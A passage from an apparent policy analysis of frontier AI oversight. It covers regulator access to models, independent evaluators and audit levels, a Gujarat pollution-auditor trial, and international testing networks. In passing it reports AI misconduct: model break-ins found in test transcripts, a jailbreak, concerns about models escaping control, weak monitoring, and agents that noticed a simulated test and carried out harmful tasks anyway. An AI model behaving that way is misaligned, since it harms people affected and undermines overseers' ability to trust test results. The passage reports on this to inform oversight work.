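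This separation would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, because an independent assessor could have checked whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything that weaker models did not. Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

The protections would depend on the details of the law. If officials could choose an assessor who was likely to agree with them, or block a model on vague grounds, an assessment would add little. De Mooy suggests limiting a review to a short list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named legal power. She also wants written reasons and appeals. Together, these measures would make Amodei's proposal much harder to abuse.

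A large developer can also benefit from strict rules. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing and could afford a compulsory assessment more easily than a new competitor could. This is a reason to limit the requirement to the most capable models and to stop large developers from controlling the supply of assessors. It does not show that the proposal is wrong, especially since Anthropic would be among the first companies whose models the government could block.

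### Expertise and speed

A legal right to a model's weights is useful only to a regulator with the expertise to use them. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Britain's AISI has more than twice as many technical staff and no enforcement work.

The AI Office can draw on outside advisers. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who works on the safety and control of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also alert the office to a dangerous model by a simple majority. A third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse, according to the Future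 of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. Using outside advisers is a reasonable way to get advice quickly, but people with other jobs cannot replace a permanent team that tests models every week.

Slow enforcement is a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in July, and by early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. In the meantime, in November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. An investigation that takes a year may end with findings about a model that few people still use. Those findings could improve how the company tests its next model, so slow enforcement is better suited to checking a developer's procedures than to stopping a particular release.

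American agencies could be even slower. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that the ordinary federal rulemaking process may not keep pace with AI. Congress could reduce the delay by writing the duty to provide access into the statute and leaving only the technical details to an agency.

### Foreign companies

The Commission can fine an American or Chinese company because that company wants to sell in Europe. The EU therefore has considerable influence over firms with many European customers, but much less over a laboratory that publishes its weights and earns little there. Recalling a model also cannot recover copies that people have already downloaded. A developer could keep its strongest model for internal use or for American customers, and argue that the model is not on the EU market.

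A regulator's legal right of access is also less certain when the developer is in another jurisdiction, because the government there can restrict access. While the June export-control letter was in force, Anthropic needed a US licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. If the Commission's powers had already applied and the Commission had demanded access for its European staff, Anthropic might have faced American penalties for agreeing and an EU fine for refusing.

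### US constitutional limits

Mark and Scher examined whether American courts would uphold a system in which companies need approval to release a model. They think Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power under an old one. They see the need for a new law and the pace of rulemaking as greater obstacles than free speech.

Free speech could still be an issue, because the First Amendment protects some computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that his code was speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to the version of a program that only a computer reads, and the dispute never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the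 algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it protected more, they expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedural safeguards.

Their analysis suggests that a duty to allow testing would be easier to defend than a power to block releases, since a company that has to admit testers remains free to publish. The company might still object that the government was forcing it to reveal trade secrets, but strict confidentiality rules, like those for the EU's experts, would weaken that objection.

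Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If a company has a legal right to release its model once it passes an assessment, officials would have to give it a fair procedure before taking that right away. Such a right would have made a decision like the June letter harder to take without a hearing.

### Who holds the six tasks

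The regulator sets the access standards, ideally in published rules that apply to every developer. The developer still opens the accounts and supplies the model, but it can no longer refuse a lawful demand from the regulator for access. The regulator does the testing itself or appoints independent experts to do it.

Under the AI Act, the developer decides on release unless the Commission intervenes, while Amodei's proposal would let the government block a release after an assessment. The regulator checks the developer's decisions, subject to review by the courts. Either the developer or the regulator can start withdrawing a model, though the regulator needs legal grounds. The developer has almost complete control over who gets early access, because the AI Act gives the Commission no general role in deciding which customers get a restricted model first.

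## The view that independent evaluators should check the developers

A regulator with a right of access still needs people who know how to examine a frontier model, and some of the most experienced examiners work for small private organisations. On this view, those organisations should examine both the models and the companies that make them, and publish their findings. The idea gained support in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that independent evaluators would work inside the company permanently. They would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026).

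### Why neither developers nor governments should mark their own work

Developers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, notes that self-assessment has a patchy record in many industries. Publishing more information would help only partly, because some details about safety and security should stay confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by reading a company's private records and publishing an opinion that investors can rely on.

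Governments have conflicts of interest too. The US administration, for example, wants the strongest models for its own agencies. Britain's AISI asked METR to independently review its own July test. A specialist body can work for governments and also examine companies, and it develops skills that neither could easily hire for occasional use.

Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's own checks. Anthropic found the three break-ins it reported in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering files to share with METR, and found a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR did not discover the fourth case itself, but without its involvement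 Anthropic might have taken much longer to notice the missed transcripts.

### Testing a model, reviewing a risk report and auditing a company

Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks and measuring how well it does. METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Staff used the model over the internet for ten business days and set it five tasks, including a contest in training a small language model on a limited budget. They did not check whether Anthropic had kept to its own safety policies or whether the model had aims of its own.

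Reviewing a risk report means checking a developer's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Testing the model could not have revealed these flaws. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release supported it.

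An audit covers the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft, how it makes decisions about safety and what its models do inside the company. METR tried part of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might start to operate outside the companies' control, which testing only the products on sale would miss.

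### The four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a process in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, and assess its practices against relevant standards. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

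| Level | What it requires | What it could establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if the company's information is accurate | The best current practice; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Whether the company manages its risks well as an organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
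| AAL-3 | The auditor takes few assumptions for granted and examines all relevant systems and processes | The same, with much greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Methods that would work even against a company trying to deceive the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor on anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that no employee can copy a model's weights without a colleague's approval. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the policy and ask the head of security about it. At AAL-2, the auditor might also inspect access records and interview engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the records were complete and that the company kept no second copy of the weights elsewhere.

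An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they change. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with extra checks after a major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

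People at AVERI, METR and Apollo Research helped write the paper, and all three organisations could gain work from its proposals. This is a reason to have someone check the auditors, as the paper also recommends.

Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of verification is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute and scientists have no settled way to measure it. She proposes that outsiders investigate the main questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. This is a strong objection to auditing claims about whether a model is safe, but a much weaker one to auditing security or record-keeping, where an auditor can check what a company does.

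### The AEF-1 standard

Several evaluators have also written a shared standard, AEF-1, through a membership body called the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for their access, independence and freedom to publish.

SecureBio, which assesses biological risks and helped write the standard, explains how it applies the standard in its own work. For access, it tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and settings. For independence and openness, it has published reports separately from the developers, including one on GPT-5.5, and plans to do so again when it thinks this necessary and helpful.

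AEF-1 can stop developers from playing evaluators off against each other only if enough evaluators refuse to work on worse terms. A developer that dislikes the conditions can look for an evaluator outside the forum.

Disclosure is easier to achieve. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 opens with a note that the work was unpaid, that METR wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR approved the final text. Readers can allow for this arrangement because METR disclosed it, but they would learn more from a report that the developer could not edit.

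### METR's October 2026 review

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. On 20 October, METR published a review of this argument, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They called their review relatively lightweight. They began it before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, so they could not check the report's claims against the company's files.

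They thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes their agreement less reassuring, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

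Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell the public that the examples had lowered its opinion of the monitoring, but outsiders could not see them and judge for themselves how serious the weakness was.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments. The company deserves credit for allowing a critical review to be published, but under these terms the public might never have heard about a more damaging one.

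The review also came out late. It covered the models of July, and by the time it was published, METR had already tested the newer Opus 5.5.

### What deeper access added

METR had access to much more information for its next project. From 12 August to 29 October, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

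METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. When it included models from all developers, one of its main measures of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate.

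Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In September Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the company could not veto the findings of its six METR evaluators. A right to redact is narrower than a veto, but when it covers most of the best evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

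A companion review shows why it still helps to have an outsider see the full report. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Without access to the private version, METR could not have told readers that the public wording was more confident than the company's own analysis.

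### Who pays the evaluators and who chooses them

The main weakness of independent evaluation is that evaluators may hesitate to criticise a developer they depend on for money or future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts the principle that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

But Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them. It has also said pooled or government funding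 would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may also want to avoid findings that would discourage customers from doing so.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent, even though it does not accept payment from developers. METR accepts free use of developers' models, which is worth a lot of money. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a grantmaker whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, whereas Anthropic has thousands.

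The complaint about numbers is fair, since a handful of people cannot watch everything a company of that size does. The complaint about independence is harder to judge. METR has criticised Anthropic sharply and publicly, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Yet in all three of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described above, it agreed with the company that the overall risk was low. That judgement may be correct, but METR has not yet publicly concluded that an Anthropic model is too dangerous to keep using, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would still give it the same access if it did.

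Gyges thinks the comparison with bank supervisors that Amodei made in September is misleading, because bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Who chooses the evaluator may therefore matter more than who pays it, since even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access and may fear losing it to a friendlier organisation.

### The Gujarat experiment

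The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial involving 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

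The control plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts.

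These results show that false reporting can become widespread when firms choose and pay their own auditors, and that a regulator can largely fix the problem without replacing the auditors. But the trial introduced the changes together, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

Some of this applies to AI. A developer that picks its own evaluator has the same incentive as a plant owner to choose a lenient one, and a second evaluator could repeat a sample of the first one's tests. But in Gujarat a technician could measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for misalignment, and two honest teams could reach different conclusions. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random, and a regulator that could punish plants for polluting. Few organisations can evaluate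 frontier AI models, and many of their findings have no legal consequences.

The trial is therefore stronger evidence against letting developers choose and pay their evaluators than for any particular replacement. It also suggests that the remedies will work better where the evaluator measures something definite, such as whether a safeguard blocks a known attack.

### Pooled funding, assignment, accreditation and legal protection

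With **pooled funding**, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so no evaluator would lose its income by upsetting a single company. The money would still come from the developers, so somebody else should set the budget. A government could fund the work itself, though the treatment of CAISI in 2026 shows how exposed evaluators might then be to political pressure.

With **assigned auditors**, a regulator or an independent body would choose each developer's auditors, instead of the developer choosing them, and could rotate them every few years. Assignment could not be fully random at first, because a specialist in biological weapons cannot replace a specialist in computer security. Random assignment within each speciality would be more practical, once there are enough evaluators. Some proposals would add federally funded research centres to the pool. *Frontier AI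 Auditing* recommends standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms.

**Accreditation** would certify that an evaluator has the necessary skills and independence. The paper proposes several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. This body could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors, and the government would approve its standards. In June the EU's AI Office asked experts what qualifications and independence it should expect from external evaluators under the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Strict requirements could shut out small nonprofits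 and leave most of the work to large consultancies, which are more likely to have other business with developers.

**Legal protection** for good-faith testing, often called a safe harbour, would help evaluators who work without a developer's invitation. A researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards may breach the company's terms of use and risk a ban or a lawsuit. A safe harbour would protect researchers who followed established practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the protection should not create a gap in liability. Liability matters because, as the July test at AISI shows, an evaluator acting in good faith can still let a model affect people outside the test.

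Assignment and pooled funding seem the most urgent of these, because they address the incentive that did so much damage in Gujarat. They are also the hardest to introduce voluntarily, because developers would have to give up choosing their own evaluators.

### Equal access for outside safety researchers

Some researchers would extend access beyond evaluators. They argue that people working on AI safety outside the companies should be able to use models as strong as those the companies' own staff use, including unreleased ones.

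The argument starts from the use of AI to do research. If the best models make their users much more productive, researchers without them will fall behind. A three-month delay in access matters little while successive models are similar, but far more if each new model speeds up research much more than the last. People inside the companies could then do years' worth of work before outsiders got the same model. Safety research would end up concentrated among people whose employers profit from fast development, and outsiders would struggle to check it.

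Several things can create such a gap. A company may never release its strongest model, or may release it months after its staff start using it. Safeguards on the public version may block harmless research along with dangerous requests. Outsiders may also be unable to train the model further for their own purposes, or to afford as much use as employees get.

OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions so that METR could evaluate it. But an evaluator with access to test a model may not be free to use it for months of other research.

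The most serious objection is security, because every additional organisation with access gives thieves another way in. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents at METR that year. In March attackers stole a key to public models and used up substantial credit. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

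Supporters reply that the added risk depends on how many outsiders get access. If there were one outsider with access for every five employees, with equally good security, the risk need not rise much. Developers also have their own reasons to build systems that stay safe even if an employee is untrustworthy, and they could let outside researchers use the same systems.

It is also hard to decide who counts as a safety researcher. A model that helps someone study how to control AI can also help them build a stronger one, and a broad programme could reveal a developer's secrets to its competitors. In the United States, a developer may also need the government's agreement. People who want AI development to slow down may prefer that fewer people use the strongest models, even if some good research goes undone.

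The case for outside access is strongest for a small number of groups whose work a developer's own staff cannot do credibly, such as checking the developer's claims about control. These groups could work through a monitored connection without holding the weights. Equal access for everybody in the field is harder to justify while developers cannot reliably tell who would use it well. Developers that give outside researchers access should publish their criteria, so that critics whom a company turns down can judge whether its reasons were good.

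### The tasks of independent evaluators

Independent evaluators can help set access standards, as they did with AEF-1, but a developer or a regulator has to accept them. The developer still decides whether to grant access, unless a law requires it to. Evaluators, the developer and any state institute share the work of testing.

Independent evaluators mainly check decisions after a developer or government has made them. They can compare a system card with the underlying evidence, find out whether a company followed its own rules, and tell the public when a private report differs from the published one. They do not decide on release, choose the early users or withdraw a model. If an evaluator finds that a company should not have released a model, the evaluator can publish a warning or alert a regulator, but someone with the power to restrict access has to act on the finding.

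## The view that countries should share the work of testing

Customers in most countries can use a new closed model soon after its launch, and people can copy published weights across any border. On this view, governments should therefore agree on how to test frontier models, divide the work and share their findings. Nine countries and the European Union already belong to a network that does some of this. But in September 2026, the White House asked the two leading American developers to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them.

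### The case for sharing the work

If a model released in California can write attacks on hospital software, hospitals in Nairobi and Lyon are in danger too, although neither Kenya nor France had any say in the release. A country that stops its developers from publishing a dangerous model's weights also achieves little if a developer in another country publishes a similar model. Kembery and colleagues expected countries to undermine one another's rules in this way, and suggested that states might eventually divide the testing of new models between them.

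Few states could do the testing alone. Most governments have no team comparable to Britain's AISI or the EU's AI Office. They would also need specialists who are scarce everywhere, such as people who can judge whether a model's advice would really help someone grow a dangerous virus.

Separate national tests also take up a developer's time. If ten institutes each took the 20 business days suggested in the EU's code, one after another, the developer would have to wait 200 business days to release its model. If they all tested at once, the developer would have to provide and secure ten sets of accounts on a model without its usual safeguards. When Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, became a partner of the US institute, it said a developer could instead test its model once and, if it wished, share the results with a global network of institutes.

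The savings would be smaller than calculated, because a second team sometimes catches the first team's mistakes. It would make sense for countries to share routine tests but repeat those that a release decision depends on.

### Four jobs for an international body

An international body could agree on test methods, share results, test models jointly or verify that developers and governments keep their promises. These jobs need very different powers, and existing bodies mainly do the easier ones.

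| Job | Who does it now | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on methods | The network of state institutes | Voluntary guidance |
| Share results | The network; the OECD, which publishes companies' reports; the UN panel, which summarises research | No power to demand results |
| Test jointly | Members of the network | Voluntary; no right to unreleased models |
| Verify commitments | No international body | None |

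The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it and Britain became its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

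The network's main work is agreeing on methods. Around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, it completed its first guidance for independent evaluators. The guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, how to bring out a model's full abilities, and which records to keep so that other evaluators can compare results. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists some broader principles that members had agreed on earlier, such as that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test and should consider how a model behaves in different languages.

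Members have not agreed on what to keep secret. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test, while withholding details such as successful jailbreaks and questions about biological weapons. Until members agree, an institute that finds something alarming has to decide for itself which other members to tell.

In 2023 the G7, a group of large democratic economies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 companies have been able to report how they follow it by answering a common OECD questionnaire on topics such as how they identify and manage risks. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't test the models. This helps readers compare companies' accounts of themselves, but they can't tell from the answers whether a company is telling the truth.

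The United Nations has more members but is even less involved in testing. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses existing research but may not prescribe policy, and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy. Neither covers military uses of AI. The panel could tell governments without a testing institute what testers elsewhere have learned, but it has no right to access models.

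AI summits have produced most of the political promises. At Bletchley Park in 2023, some governments and leading companies agreed that states should help test models before release. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and governments agreed to link their institutes, which led to the network. Later summits in Paris and New Delhi covered more subjects, including economic development. No permanent inspectorate checks whether governments and companies keep their promises.

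### The American and British tests of 2024

The closest precedent for joint testing before release involved only two countries. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed that their safety institutes would work together, and later that year the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and published their findings after each model's release.

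Both developers were American and gave access voluntarily. The institutes ran partly different tests on the same model and could compare their conclusions, so each government learned more than it would have from its own work alone. This was a practical arrangement between two close allies with capable teams, so it is a weak guide to what ten members could manage.

### The network's three joint exercises

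The whole network began with easier exercises. In all three that it has published, members tested models that were already available, mainly to find out how to test together.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Led by the US, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages |
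| Languages, 2025 | Singapore (lead), Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| Agents, 2025 | The same nine members, with Singapore and Britain each leading one part | Two unnamed models in each part | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages; hacking challenges |

The pilot is the most informative about why institutes' results differ. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore at first measured 89.9% accuracy on the mathematics test, against 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The three teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's output. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's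 figure rose to 96.2%.

On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 when the American team tested it, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. No team had made a mistake. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two had used basic instructions. On a test of a dangerous skill, the same gap could lead one government to think a model safe and another to think it unsafe. Sharing a score is therefore of limited use unless the institute also shares how hard it tried to get the model to perform well.

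For the language exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and also tested the models in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Cantonese, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. A monolingual team could easily miss such responses, which is good evidence for sharing the work.

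The agent exercise tested models that can use tools, such as a simulated email account or payment system. In the part on fraud and data leaks, Seah, Zheng and colleagues gave two models 156 tasks in each language (*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). One model behaved safely in 33–57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14–35%. Small differences between languages mean little because the sample was small and each test ran only once. A few times, a model identified its surroundings as simulated and carried out the harmful task while warning against doing so in the real world. The exercise took place a year before the test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

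Two other AI models also graded the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with the human graders in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, usually by being too lenient. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Networks therefore cannot save much labour by automating the grading, at least in languages where human experts are hardest to find.

For the hacking challenges, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office each varied different settings on the same two open models. No single institute had to try every setting, which is how supporters of this view want the work divided. Doubling the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely improved its success rate, and ten attempts at each task gave little more certainty than five. Results like these save later testers time.

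The three exercises show that institutes can agree on methods and find each other's errors. They are weaker evidence that the network could help decide whether to release a model, because none of them examined an unreleased model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published exercise after the one on agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, although the testers used hacking challenges that CAISI had adapted.

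### The hold on British access in autumn 2026

Britain's institute, AISI, has tested more unreleased models than most, but depends on American companies for many of them. On 9 September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, both in the US and abroad.

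On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the models launched that week.

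A senior American official told Politico that the United States should get access first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

According to Stan, Anthropic appeared to have agreed. The reports were less clear about OpenAI, which declined to comment. Neither company objected to the request, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

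On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher, summarising its account, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the administration and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report.

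The usual figure of 17 days is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. But Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so AISI went without it for at least a month. Either the White House made its request well before the press heard of it, or Anthropic began withholding the model before anyone formally asked.

The official's reason makes more sense for early use than for testing. If a model can find flaws in American government networks, the agencies that run them have a fair claim to a few days' head start on repairs. But Britain's AISI wanted to study the model and its safeguards. The US had not kept it from testing Fable 5 before that model's release in June, and that testing caused no known harm to American systems.

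The hold also disadvantaged the United States. Earlier British tests had helped American developers repair their safeguards, and such help is most useful before a launch. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, AISI could test the released model but could no longer warn Anthropic in advance.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two months later, the US government shared more sensitive information with Britain. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, they said they had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the United States had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current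 use.

The September question was about who could examine a model, whereas in December Britain received a finding. A finding is easier to share than access to a model because the government sharing it can choose what to include and whom to tell, and the model stays where it is. Britain also urgently needed to know, since its own networks use the same mathematics.

The two cases suggest that allies will warn each other about a serious danger even while they are arguing about access. But a country that receives only findings relies on another government to look for them. It cannot test the model itself, and it may never hear of a weakness that the other government prefers to keep for its spies. The briefing is also a poor example for the wider network, because Britain and the United States have exchanged secret intelligence for decades through the Five Eyes alliance, and six of the network's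 ten members are outside it.

### Secrecy and national advantage

The security objection to outside access also applies to foreign governments. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Giving nine more institutes access, with different security standards, would be unlikely to make the models more secure.

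This is a strong argument against sending a helpful-only model to the whole network, but a weak one against agreeing on methods. Dividing the work could also partly address it. One trusted institute could test the model on the developer's servers, using questions from the other institutes, and share the results with them. The others would have to trust its work, though they could check a sample of it after release.

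Governments may also refuse to share because they want an advantage. Kommersant reports that President Trump said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. A country that sees a powerful model first can repair its systems, equip its agencies and give its companies an early start. If each government with a leading developer reasons this way, governments without one will try to build their own models or write laws that demand access, and the United States would lose some of its influence over those models and laws.

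The complaint about interference applies more to a global regulator than to AISI, an ally's technical institute with no power to stop an American release. Any scheme must still deal with this political objection. Butcher describes the two governments as divided over regulation. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

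### Countries left out

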